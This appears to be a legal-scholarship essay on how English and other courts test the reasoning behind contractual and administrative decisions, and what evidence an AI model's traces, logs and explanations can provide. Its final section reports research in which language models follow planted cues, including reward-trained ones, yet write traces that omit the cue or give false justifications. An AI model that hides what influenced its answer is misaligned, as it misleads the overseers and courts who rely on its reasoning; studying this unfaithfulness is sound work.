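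Lord Neuberger was also wary of reading much into what the investigators had not written. He quoted Lord Hoffmann's remark in an earlier case that a trial judge's findings are "inherently an incomplete statement" of the impression the evidence made, and he saw no reason to expect fuller statements from people who are not lawyers. A reasoning trace is also an incomplete statement, but the remark is of limited help to a company that relies on one. Lord Hoffmann was explaining why appeal judges should respect the parts of a trial judge's assessment that the judge could not put into words. That respect depends on confidence in how experienced people weigh evidence, and a company would have to give the court another reason to extend it to a language model.

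### A letter that did not survive questioning

Ihuoma (2020), in *The Limits Of Contractual Discretion*, describes *UK Acorn Finance v Markel*, a case in which the decision-maker's own answers undermined his company's letter. A lender had obtained judgments against a firm of surveyors, CLS, over negligent valuations. The judgments came to more than £13 million, according to Mills & Reeve's *High Court considers Insurers' duty to act rationally* (2020). CLS was insolvent, so the lender claimed against CLS's insurer, Markel.

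Markel refused to pay because CLS had confirmed, before its policies were renewed, that it did no work for sub-prime lenders. Markel used that term for any lender other than a high street lender or a building society, and CLS had worked for some of these. But the policies required Markel to overlook a false statement if CLS could establish "to Our satisfaction" that the statement had been made innocently. In February 2016 Markel wrote that it had "considered the matter carefully", that CLS had been deliberately dishonest, and that it was therefore treating the policies as void.

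Judge Pelling, sitting in the High Court, held that the Braganza duty applied to Markel's decision, and that it was for Markel to show that it had decided rationally. The man who took the decision was a Mr McKechnie. At paragraph 73 the judge set out what he had to ask:

1. Did Mr McKechnie fail to take into account anything he ought to have considered, or take into account anything he ought to have ignored?
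2. Would the decision have been the same without any such errors?
3. Was it a decision that no reasonable decision-maker could have reached on the material that he ought to have considered?

In this sequence, the process limb comes first, then materiality, then the outcome limb. The judge said that he would have to consider the outcome even if Markel succeeded on process and materiality. But he found it hard to see how a decision could stand if the claimant had won on both.

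Several answers in cross-examination satisfied the judge that Markel had not approached the question of dishonesty "with an open mind". It had also failed to consider that people make false statements by mistake more often than they lie. Before the 2014 renewal, CLS had told Markel about a claim against it by Waterman Capital, a sub-prime lender. Markel missed this obvious clue that CLS was not trying to hide its sub-prime work. Expert Evidence, a firm that supplies expert witnesses, reports that the link to sub-prime lending came out during cross-examination. Mills & Reeve add that Markel should have disregarded CLS's late notification of an unrelated claim.

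The judge concluded that the whole exercise amounted to "little more than a reference to the falsity of the representations" and the fact that CLS was working for such lenders at the time. The errors affected all of it, so he could not say that Markel would have reached the same decision without them. The lender recovered £16 million, according to *Adam Kramer and Sophia Dzwig succeed in £16m insurance claim*, an announcement by its barristers' chambers, 3VB.

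The evidence also showed how the decision had gone wrong. Mills & Reeve report that the judge did not blame Mr McKechnie personally, because nobody had trained him to deal with such a case. Markel's claims manual gave no guidance on it either, according to Expert Evidence. When a company uses a language model, the instructions it gives the system serve the same purpose as that manual, and a claimant can check whether they also lack guidance on the kind of case in dispute.

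### The meeting without minutes

Unlike Markel, which had written a letter, the company in the High Court case *Watson & Ors v watchfinder.co.uk Ltd* (2017) gave no reasons when it refused, so the judge had to work out what its directors had been thinking.

Watchfinder sold second-hand watches, mostly online. Three business consultants had an option to buy 5% of its shares for £150,000, but could exercise it only with the consent of a majority of the board. Between 2010 and 2016 the company's annual turnover grew from £11 million to £60 million, so the option had become very valuable. When the consultants tried to exercise it in March 2016, Watchfinder's solicitors replied only that the board had not consented.

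Mr Hennell, the managing director, then gave several accounts. In September 2016 he called the board's power an "unconditional veto" and said the consultants were to get shares only if Richemont, a luxury goods group, invested in the company. In December he mentioned for the first time that the board had voted, but did not say when. At a hearing in March 2017, the judge heard that the meeting had taken place in September 2016, and later that it had taken place in March 2016. By his third witness statement, Mr Hennell was relying mainly on the consultants' poor performance, and said the directors had "constantly updated" themselves about it.

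His oral evidence contradicted much of this. He said that two of the other four directors at the meeting had not known who the consultants' firm was. The consultation between directors turned out to date from 2014. He also accepted that he had refused partly because he did not want his own shareholding diluted.

Nobody had taken minutes. The documents from the time were an agenda listing the option as the second of five discussion points, a pack of financial figures and a diary entry. After the meeting, a director had sent Mr Hennell an undated note. Mr Hennell described it as an explanation of that director's vote, but the judge thought most of it had a different purpose. Watchfinder's solicitor had also written in a statement that a refusal "would not have been unreasonable". This wording suggested to the judge that the company would have to justify the decision after the event, because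 there had been no substantive discussion to rely on.

The judge found that the board had dealt with the option "extremely quickly", and that only Mr Hennell had said anything about it. The court ordered Watchfinder to honour the option, according to Penningtons' *Defining the limits of discretion in share schemes* (2017).

Mr Hennell's changes of emphasis were useful evidence because he had attended one meeting and should have been able to give a consistent account of it. Inconsistent explanations from a language model are harder to interpret, because randomness in its choice of words can produce different explanations of the same decision without any motive to change the story.

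### Seven hundred pages in forty-three minutes

In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia reached its conclusion without hearing from the decision-maker, the immigration minister. The minister had cancelled the visas of two men, Mr Carrascalao and Mr Taulahi, partly because of their past involvement with motorcycle gangs. At 4.15 pm on 14 December 2016, the court set those decisions aside and ordered the men's immediate release. Officials had expected to lose and were ready to prepare fresh papers.

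| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.37 pm | The department emails the Carrascalao papers, about 370 pages, to the minister's office |
| 7.43 pm | It emails the Taulahi papers, about 330 pages |
| 7.49 pm | One of the minister's staff texts that he should have it sorted in 40 minutes |
| 8.08 pm | The department sends corrected Carrascalao papers |
| 8.18 pm | The minister cancels Mr Taulahi's visa |
| 8.25 pm | The minister cancels Mr Carrascalao's visa |

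Both men were still in detention. The minister's department had drafted his reasons, nine pages in one case and ten in the other, and he had signed them without changing a word. In both, he stated that he had given full consideration to all the information before him.

The judges allowed five minutes for printing and collating each set of papers. That left the minister at most 43 minutes for both cases, with 30 for Mr Taulahi's and 13 for Mr Carrascalao's unless he divided the time differently. They held this was too short for the "active intellectual process" the law required. He could use accurate summaries, and he might have remembered something from cancelling the same visas seven or eight months earlier. But he still had to understand the department's submissions, decide whether to look at the attachments and review the draft reasons. The consequences for the two men and their families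 were also serious.

The judges also said that phrases such as "I considered" and "I accepted" in the minister's reasons should not be "mere verbal formulae", because each should mean that he had engaged with a particular matter and formed a view. Forming so many views would have taken considerable time. The judges accepted that he might sincerely have believed he had given everything full consideration, but his belief did not settle whether he had. Neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence, which made the judges more confident in their conclusion.

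A person challenging a decision has to prove by clear evidence that the decision-maker failed to consider the relevant matters. Mr Carrascalao lost on a narrower argument about the few pages his solicitor had sent in. The Federal Court of Australia would not infer that the minister had given those pages only token consideration, because the shortage of time was weak evidence of how the minister had treated so little material.

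This sort of calculation works because everyone knows roughly how fast a person can read. It would prove nothing about a language model, which can process hundreds of pages in far less time, but it could still be used against a manager who is supposed to check the model's work. If the company's logs show that he approved sixty refusals in an hour, ticking a box each time to confirm that he had considered the file will not help him much.

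### Reasons that arrive later

Some courts limit the reasons a decision-maker can rely on once a challenge has begun. The leading English authority in public law is *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov*, a Court of Appeal decision reported in 1996. Mr Ermakov and his family had left Greece for London, where he applied to the council for housing. The council decided that he had made himself homeless intentionally, and wrote that it was not satisfied the family had suffered the harassment they described. In the court proceedings, a housing officer said instead that he had been prepared to accept the family's account, but thought they could reasonably have stayed where they were.

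Hutchison LJ held that a court could admit evidence to clarify the stated reasons and, in exceptional cases, to correct or add to them, such as by supplying a missing word. The council could not save its decision with evidence that its real reasons were wholly different from the ones it had given. In *R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), Stanley Burnton J said that before accepting late reasons, a court should consider, among other things, whether they are consistent with the original reasons and whether there is a real risk that they were composed afterwards to support the decision.

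American courts apply a similar rule to federal agencies. In *SEC v Chenery* (1943), the securities regulator had refused to let a company's managers profit from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The regulator relied on principles it had drawn from earlier court decisions. The US Supreme Court thought those decisions did not support the result, and it refused to uphold the order on grounds the regulator had not used. The regulator then made the same order again, relying on its own experience and the purposes of the statute, and the court upheld it in 1947.

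*Department of Homeland Security v Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned the government's decision to end DACA, a programme that protected from deportation people who had been brought to the country as children. The acting secretary based the 2017 decision on advice that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, after a judge had asked for a fuller explanation, her successor added policy reasons. Chief Justice Roberts, for the majority, refused to consider them. The department could explain its original reasoning more fully or take a new decision, but it could not defend the old decision with new reasons. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed because he thought the rule should stop lawyers from inventing justifications in court, but not stop the responsible official from explaining the decision.

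The *Chenery* rule holds an agency to the reasons it gave, but does not by itself test whether those were its real reasons. In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said he wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court found this explanation contrived, because the evidence suggested that he had decided to add the question before looking for a reason.

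None of the leading English contract cases states a limit like the one in *Ermakov*, and there are good reasons to doubt that one applies. The council in *Ermakov* had a statutory duty to give reasons with its decision, while a party to a contract usually has no such duty unless the contract imposes one. In *UK Acorn*, Judge Pelling refused to consider whether Markel should have met the surveyors before deciding. Ihuoma reports that he held that *Braganza* brought only the two limbs of the *Wednesbury* test from public law into private law. On that view, a public law restriction on evidence would not apply either.

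In contract cases, courts have in practice considered reasons given late. The judges in *Braganza* took account of BP's second report, which came nearly two years after the first. That report was more than a late explanation, because Mr Sullivan had reconsidered his decision in light of it. Lord Neuberger also relied on Mr Sullivan's evidence that he had not concluded it was suicide by eliminating every other explanation, which would have been an error of law. In *Watson*, the judge heard every version of Mr Hennell's reasons and treated the later ones with caution.

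An English court will probably admit reasons a party gives after the event, and then decide how far to believe them. Those reasons help the party only if they are evidence of what it considered when it decided. The ordinary rule about ending a contract, from *Boston Deep Sea Fishing v Ansell* (1888), is different. Under that rule, a party that gave a bad reason can usually defend itself with a good one that existed at the time, even if it did not know of that reason then. Applying it here would defeat the purpose of the process limb, which concerns the reasoning that actually took place.

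If a company asks its AI system to explain a refusal months later, the model has no record of the earlier run except the text the company supplies. Its explanation therefore has about as much evidential value as one from a new employee who has just read the file.

### How well people know their own reasons

Courts that question people about their decisions assume that those people have some idea why they acted as they did. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson cast doubt on this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the one they thought best. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When the shoppers were asked to explain their choices, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. In the terms used for traces, their accounts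 were incomplete and, since the pairs did not differ in quality, apparently also unsound.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour as an onlooker would, by thinking of a plausible cause. Critics thought the evidence did not go that far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) pointed out that the effect of position appears only when someone compares many shoppers, whereas each shopper saw only one display. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), suggested that shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right and tended to prefer the latest one. If so, a shopper who mentioned quality correctly reported the comparison she had made, but not what had biased it.

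Later experimenters got around some of these objections by secretly switching what people had chosen. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Even on the most generous count, participants noticed only about a quarter of the switches. Some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

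Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried something similar with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They gave 160 people a questionnaire and secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements each person had rated. When participants reviewed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and about half argued for the opposite of what they had said before.

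Choosing between photographs of strangers is very different from refusing a widow's claim, and some participants may have noticed a switch without mentioning it. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) also found that the effect depends on how people are questioned. They repeated the experiment with photographs, but for some choices an interviewer first helped the participant recall in detail how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected the switch in 80% of cases.

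Cross-examination is much less gentle and usually happens years later, but it can also make a witness go back over a decision step by step. In the contract cases, the most useful answers were often about events. Mr Hennell could say who had spoken at the meeting and who had never heard of the consultants. The judge could work out from this how little the board had considered, whatever Mr Hennell believed about his own motives.

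### When there is nobody to question

If a language model had refused the surveyors' claim in *UK Acorn*, its trace would very likely have included a paragraph on whether the false statement was an honest mistake, and perhaps another on the Waterman claim. The lender's barrister could have criticised those paragraphs, but could not have asked the model what it had assumed before it began to write. Mr McKechnie's answers to questions of that kind showed that his mind was closed.

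A barrister could type questions to the model, but it would have no memory of the decision to test its answers against, and it might agree with a leading question. It cannot take an oath or be punished for lying. The court also cannot draw the inference that the Australian judges drew when the minister did not testify, because the company has no such witness to call.

In English courts, a party who wants the court to reject a witness's evidence on an important point generally has to challenge the witness about it in cross-examination, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *TUI v Griffiths* (2023). This gives the witness a fair chance to answer. In *Braganza*, Lord Neuberger found it difficult to criticise Mr Sullivan for not asking Mrs Braganza about her emails, partly because nobody had cross-examined him about it. A reasoning trace involves no witness who is owed that chance, so a company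 should not be able to argue that its trace is reliable because nobody has cross-examined the model.

The company's staff can still give evidence. The person who wrote the system's instructions can explain their wording, and a manager who approved the refusal can describe what he checked. But if the barrister asked either of them whether the system had kept an open mind about dishonesty, they could only refer her back to the trace.

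## What records an AI decision leaves, and what each can prove

A company whose witnesses can only refer the court to the reasoning trace may have no trace to produce. The largest American providers do not show customers the raw reasoning of the models they host, and they usually delete their own copies of a customer's data within weeks. But the trace is only one part of the decision record, which is everything anyone keeps about a decision. Other parts are easier to obtain, and some are better evidence.

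| Record | When it is made | Who usually holds it | Can the holder alter it? | What it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and documents supplied | Before the answer | The company | Yes | Availability |
| Retrieval and action logs | During the run | The company, or the provider for tools it hosts | Yes, unless the storage prevents it | Availability and the order of events |
| Raw trace | Before the answer | The provider, or a company that runs the model itself | Yes, if the copy is readable | Mention, and weakly weighing |
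| Summary of the trace | During the run, by another model | The company, if it asked for one | Yes | Mention, at second hand |
| Explanation requested later | Days or years afterwards | The company | Yes, and it can ask again for a better one | Very little |
| Reasons sent to the other party | After the answer | Both parties | Not without the other side noticing | What the company claimed at the time |

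None of these records can show on its own whether a matter changed the result. Showing that usually requires rerunning the system with a fact changed.

### What reached the model

The instructions and documents given to the model are most useful as evidence when something is missing from them. If a company left the weather forecast out of the file, the model cannot have considered that forecast, however careful its trace looks.

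The text a model reads can differ from the file on the company's system. Software may lose a handwritten note when it converts a scan to text, or cut a long document short. Many systems also search a large file and give the model only the passages that match a query, which engineers call retrieval. Suppose an employer gave Mr Braganza's file to such a system, and the search returned eight passages about his emails and record-keeping but none about the engine work planned for that morning. The trace would probably contain a long discussion of suicide and very little about an accident. A log of the retrieved passages would show that the model was given nothing about the engine work.

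An action log lists the system's actions, such as running a search, opening a document or drafting a letter, with the time of each. It might show that the system drafted a refusal before it opened the medical report. Unless the report had reached the model some other way, that would be better evidence of whether the system weighed it than anything in the trace, because a document cannot affect text the model wrote before receiving it. The Australian judges in *Carrascalao* reasoned from timestamps in much the same way.

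### Raw traces, summaries and encrypted copies

According to *Thinking*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A customer can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but the newer models return no readable reasoning by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and supplies a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, with summaries off by default.

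Some other models do provide raw traces. The Chinese developer DeepSeek returns the chain of thought as readable text alongside the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. A company can also run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone may download, on its own computers. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how people who host its open-weight model can return the raw trace to users. Whether a company can produce a raw trace therefore depends largely on which model it uses.

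A summary is a poor substitute for the full trace in a dispute about what a system considered. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. But a lawyer may care most about a passing remark, such as a single reference to what the death benefit would cost, and a summariser is likely to drop it. If a summary doesn't mention a matter, that is therefore weak evidence that the trace didn't either. The summary can also give a point more or less emphasis than the trace did.

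People can easily mistake one kind of text for another. Some newer Claude models write short progress notes for the person watching them work. If the customer has asked for summaries of the model's reasoning, the notes come back in the same form, and nothing distinguishes the two. Google Cloud's *Thinking* opens by describing the company's Agent Studio as a place to view the "full thinking process", but later calls what appears there a summary. So a manager who testifies that he saved the model's full reasoning may be honestly mistaken.

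Providers charge for every token of the raw trace and include token counts in their responses, so the counts offer a rough check on how much of the reasoning a company has produced. If it produces a 200-word summary of a run that used 9,000 reasoning tokens, most of the reasoning is missing. Some models skip the reasoning step when a request looks easy, so a missing trace is not always suspicious.

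All three American providers can return the reasoning to customers in encrypted form, which the customer's software sends back so that the model can continue from where it stopped. A company that saves this encrypted text may hold the last surviving copy of the raw trace, but it would need the provider's help to read it. None of these providers offers decryption for litigation in its developer guides.

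The encrypted text might also help to detect tampering. Anthropic's newest models check whether the customer has changed the instructions or an earlier message since the model produced the reasoning, and Anthropic may reject the request if so. With GPT-6.2 and later models, OpenAI discards the reasoning and reports a mismatch if the customer has edited the text before it, though deleting a whole item does not by itself trigger this. OpenAI describes discarding the reasoning as a safeguard against rivals who train their own models on its outputs. An expert witness could perhaps use such a check to test whether a company had edited the file it disclosed, but only while the model remained in service.

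Sending the encrypted reasoning back to the model also improves a later explanation a little, because many models can then use the original trace as well as the file. The explanation would still be only as good as the trace, and Anthropic warns that its newer models may refuse to set out their internal reasoning in a reply.

The letter of refusal is the one record the claimant already has. It records what the company claimed before anyone sued, so the claimant can compare it with the logs and any later explanation. It isn't reliable evidence of how the system decided.

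### How long the copies last

A claimant in England normally has six years to sue for breach of contract, but AI providers rarely keep their copies of inputs and outputs for six months. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs sent through its programming interface (API) within 30 days, but may keep them for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. OpenAI says it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days and, by default, stores responses from its main API for at least 30 days. Some of its other services keep conversations until the customer deletes them, and in ChatGPT Enterprise the customer's administrators set the period. Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*.

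A legal obligation can extend these periods, but customers who handle sensitive data often want no retention at all. In August 2026 Anthropic ruled this out for its most capable models by requiring at least 30 days' retention. By September it was backing away from the requirement after businesses objected (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Zero retention is good for privacy, but it means that a court will increasingly depend on the customer's own copy.

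The company may have a copy without knowing it. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes customer-owned logs that cover an interaction from the user's request to the model's response. Logging is on by default for one of Google's interfaces, and for another in projects created since 26 October 2026, but the project's owner can turn it off. A litigator should ask early how these settings are configured and who has changed them.

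BP's two reports were nearly two years apart. On that timetable, providers would delete every copy they held for the default period before anyone thought to ask for it.

### Complete records and true ones

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) separates four properties that a record, such as a company's completed decision form, may have. Conformance means that the record has the required fields and that they agree with each other, which software can check. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough for a reader to understand and challenge the decision, so a person has to judge it. Fidelity means that the record's account of the decision is true. Merits concern whether the decision was right.

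Disputes under the process limb are mostly about fidelity, while those under the outcome limb are closer to disputes about merits. Conformance is the property that compliance software measures best, but it has no direct legal equivalent.

Brandes tested how well software can detect defective records. The test used three invented records, about a label in a dataset, the release of a photograph and a change to a clinical trial's registration, from which Brandes made 164 variants with one defect each. A check against the schema, a template of required fields, rejected the 51 variants that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, many of which had blank answers. With three more checks for faults such as empty fields and inconsistent dates, the software rejected all 164. Brandes acknowledges that this result shows little about real records, because Brandes designed both the defects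 and the checks.

A separate example matters more for a court. In the original label record, three people had voted two to one, and a software prediction had sided with the minority. Brandes changed the dissenting vote and the prediction to agree with the majority and removed a note of remaining doubt. The false version passed every check and was adequate for a human reader. Someone could discover the changes only by comparing the false version with a record that the decision-maker had not written, such as the voting platform's own log.

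Another example truthfully recorded a bad decision. The system had applied a rule about changes made after a trial began to a change made before it began. No general check caught the error, but a reader could, because the record included both the rule and the dates. A truthful, detailed record can therefore help the claimant more than the company that kept it.

Real forms also get empty answers. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content, as EU law requires. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, and one had the French word for "empty" in the required box for the facts. A box headed "relevant matters considered" would probably get similar entries, and a language model's entries would be more fluent but no more reliable.

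Some people deliberately manipulate records. Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners about record-keeping meant to hold organisations to account. Most of those who had seen it change their organisation thought the change was for the better. But some respondents described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events into favourable categories or falsified entries. In one account, staff altered records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. The survey does not establish how common this is in companies that use AI to make contractual decisions, but it is a good reason to look for a copy of the record outside the department that made the decision.

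### How the records reach an English court

The Civil Procedure Rules define a document as anything that records information, which includes prompts, logs, traces and encrypted text. In standard disclosure, a party must disclose the documents it relies on, as well as any that damage its own case or that support or damage another party's. The Business and Property Courts, which hear most large contract disputes, follow Practice Direction 57AD instead. Under it, the court usually decides issue by issue what the parties must search for, but a party must always disclose documents it knows to be adverse.

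These duties cover documents that are or have been in a party's control, including any it has a right to inspect or copy. A company controls the conversations stored in its account with a provider. It probably does not control the readable raw trace if the provider refuses to show it to customers, though this appears to be untested. The claimant could ask the court to order the provider to disclose the trace under rule 31.17, but many providers are abroad, which adds delay and may defeat the application.

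A supplier's records can be decisive evidence in a case. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), subpostmasters whom the Post Office had blamed for shortfalls argued that its Horizon accounting software was at fault. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, kept a log of known errors. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing it, but the log later helped the High Court find that Horizon had contained serious faults.

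Under Practice Direction 57AD, anyone who knows they may become a party to proceedings must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant documents. They have to suspend routine deletion and try to stop third parties from destroying documents held for them. For an AI decision, this duty may arise too late, because the claimant may not complain until after the provider has deleted its copy. If the company has to show that it decided rationally, as BP and Markel had to, the missing record will hurt the company most. SCL warns that a court might find that a company unable to explain its system had in effect been "throwing darts at a dart board", a phrase from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Hills v Niksun* (2016).

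If a company's lawyers ask the model for explanations mainly for use in the litigation, those explanations may be privileged from disclosure. The other side may then see only the one the company chooses to rely on.

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party relies on to prove that what it asserts is true. It is a smaller obstacle than non-lawyers expect, because since the Civil Evidence Act 1995 a civil court cannot exclude evidence merely for being hearsay. A claimant who uses a trace only to show that the system produced certain words is not relying on their truth. A company is using the words much more like hearsay if it cites "I have weighed the possibility of an accident" as proof that the system weighed it.

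It is less clear whether the Act applies to text that no person wrote. Courts have long treated the output of some automatic instruments as real evidence, which is a physical trace of events rather than a person's statement. In *The Statue of Liberty* (1968), about a collision between two ships, the court admitted a film of radar echoes that equipment had recorded without human involvement. A retrieval log fits the description of real evidence well, but a reasoning trace fits it badly. A ship causes its own radar echo, whereas a model can write that it weighed a matter that had no effect on its answer.

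The classification makes little difference to whether a civil court will admit the trace, but section 4 of the Act is a useful guide to its weight. It directs the court to consider, among other things, whether the maker recorded the statement at the time, whether anyone involved had a motive to misrepresent, and whether the statement is an edited account. Timing counts in favour of a raw trace. A court may give a summary less weight because it is by definition an edited account.

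Under rule 32.19, a party who receives a disclosed document is taken to accept that it is genuine unless they serve notice requiring the other side to prove it. A claimant who suspects someone has altered a log should therefore serve that notice in time. A party who accepts that a trace is genuine accepts that the model wrote it, but can still dispute whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its decision.

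The Civil Evidence Act 1968 required a party relying on computer evidence to prove, among other things, that the computer had been working properly. The 1995 Act removed that requirement, and courts now generally presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Many lawyers and computer scientists criticised this presumption after the Horizon scandal, in which hundreds of subpostmasters were wrongly convicted. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, but only for criminal proceedings. A Civil Justice Council working group set up that year covers lawyers' use of AI to prepare court documents. Neither project would settle how a civil court should treat a reasoning trace.

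Even applied in full, the presumption would not help a company much, because it supports the inference that the computer stored and displayed the text correctly. A language model that is working perfectly can still produce an incomplete or unsound trace.

### What to preserve when the decision is made

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" covering each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A company could keep something similar for each system it uses. That would not replace a record of the individual decision, which should include:

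- the exact text sent to the model, in order, with the system's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the documents as the model received them;
- everything the model returned, including summaries, encrypted reasoning and token counts;
- retrieval and action logs, with times;
- the exact model version, the provider and interface used, the date and every setting;
- drafts, the reasons sent, and a log of what any human reviewer opened and changed.

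The settings recorded in a log may not be the ones the system used. OpenAI lets a customer change how much effort some models put into reasoning partway through a conversation, but the response still reports the original level. DeepSeek's reasoning mode accepts a value for temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, but ignores it. Someone who found a temperature of zero in that log might wrongly conclude that the system would give the same answer every time. Anthropic's newer models reject any temperature but the default, so nobody can change it to remove the randomness from a later run.

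The company should store a copy where the people who made the decision cannot edit it. It can also calculate a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and give that hash to an outsider. Data protection law bars a company from keeping personal data longer than it needs to, so the company should decide how long to keep these records and write down why. The six-year limit for contract claims is an obvious starting point.

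A company cannot preserve a model that a provider hosts. Once the provider withdraws the model, the company can repeat the case only on a different one, which may behave differently. A company that receives a serious complaint should therefore find out when the provider plans to retire the model, and run any tests before then. If the company uses an open-weight model, it can keep the model files.

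## When the trace leaves out what influenced the decision

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that models do not reliably mention what influenced their answers. So even if a company has kept the full raw trace of a refusal, and the trace never mentions an irrelevant matter such as the cost of a death benefit, this does not prove that the cost played no part. It would be proof only if the model always wrote about the cost when the cost affected its answer.

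### Planting a cue

Researchers usually test this with multiple-choice questions and a cue, which is a piece of added information that should not affect the answer.

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with the cue added, such as a note that a professor favours answer C.
3. They pick out the cases in which the model switched to the answer the cue suggested.
4. They count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the cue.

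The result is an acknowledgement rate:

acknowledgement rate = influenced cases in which the trace acknowledges the cue ÷ all influenced cases

The researchers leave out cases in which the cue changed nothing, because a trace that omits it there is not incomplete.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this method on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave the models worked examples arranged so that the correct answer was always (A), then asked a new question. The models tended to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Across 13 sets of reasoning problems, cues of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36%. In another test, the models gave answers that matched social stereotypes and justified them on other grounds. That last result is probably the most worrying for an insurer,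 whose model might treat a claimant's ethnicity as a sign of fraud but write only about inconsistent dates on the claim form.

Those models are long obsolete, and they reasoned step by step only because the researchers told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They added six kinds of cue to questions from MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a cue changed the answer, Claude acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time.

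So in most of the cases where something irrelevant had changed the answer, a reader of the trace would have found no sign of it. A company therefore cannot satisfy the process limb just by showing that its trace contains nothing improper. Showing that the trace is long and thorough does not help either. Chen's team found that traces that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it (recounted in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*).

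Chen's team also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a cue pointed to. The models learned to follow the cue but usually mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. They often gave false justifications instead, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). A company that trains its system to keep payouts low could create similar conditions, because the training would reward refusals whatever reasons the model gave.

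### Twelve models, five cues

Young put 498 MMLU and GPQA questions to 12 open-weight models, first without a cue and then with each of six cues, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five of the cues consisted of added text, and these changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning openly relied on the cue in 69.7% of those cases. As a check, Young also had software search the traces for telltale words such as "professor" and had three other models judge the traces with no match.

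| What the cue told the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gave this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
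| Someone had got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models openly relied on a stolen answer much more often than on their own earlier answer or a professor's opinion. This is a problem for a court, because a contract file is more likely to contain an opinion or an earlier answer than a stolen one. A claims manager may have written in the margin that he expects a refusal. Or a claimant may ask a company to think again, as Mrs Braganza did, and the company may send the file back to the same model with its first refusal attached. If the model then refuses mainly because it refused before, it has not reconsidered the claim, but its trace may discuss only the evidence.

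Acknowledgement rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. The newer DeepSeek and Qwen models did better than older ones from the same developers, which suggests that training can help.

An average for one model can be misleading too. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the second-best overall rate, at 84.9%, but acknowledged the cue about an earlier conversation only 16.7% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader in 96.4% of cases and the professor in 24.2%. If a company's expert witness relies on a model's good overall rate, the claimant's barrister should ask how the model did with the kind of influence in dispute.

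Experiments give very different figures even for the same model. Young's rate for DeepSeek R1 was 74.8%, almost double what Chen's team had found. Young suggests that the newer experiment used more explicit cues and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed in the meantime.

An incomplete trace can also hurt the company by leaving out something that properly influenced the decision. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which DeepSeek R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

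### Mentioning a cue without admitting its effect

The two methods' results differ most for the professor cue. The second method counted 97.3% of traces as acknowledging the professor, because the software accepted any trace that mentioned one. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view, and found that it did in only 53.9%. Many traces therefore mentioned the professor without presenting the professor's view as a reason for the answer.

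In litigation, a trace in which the model promises to ignore a factor could mislead more than a trace that never mentions it. For example, a model might write that the cost of the benefit is irrelevant, that it will put the cost aside, and that the evidence points to suicide. A judge might take this as a sign of care, but the cost may still have affected the model's answer, just as a manager may sincerely promise to ignore something and then fail to.

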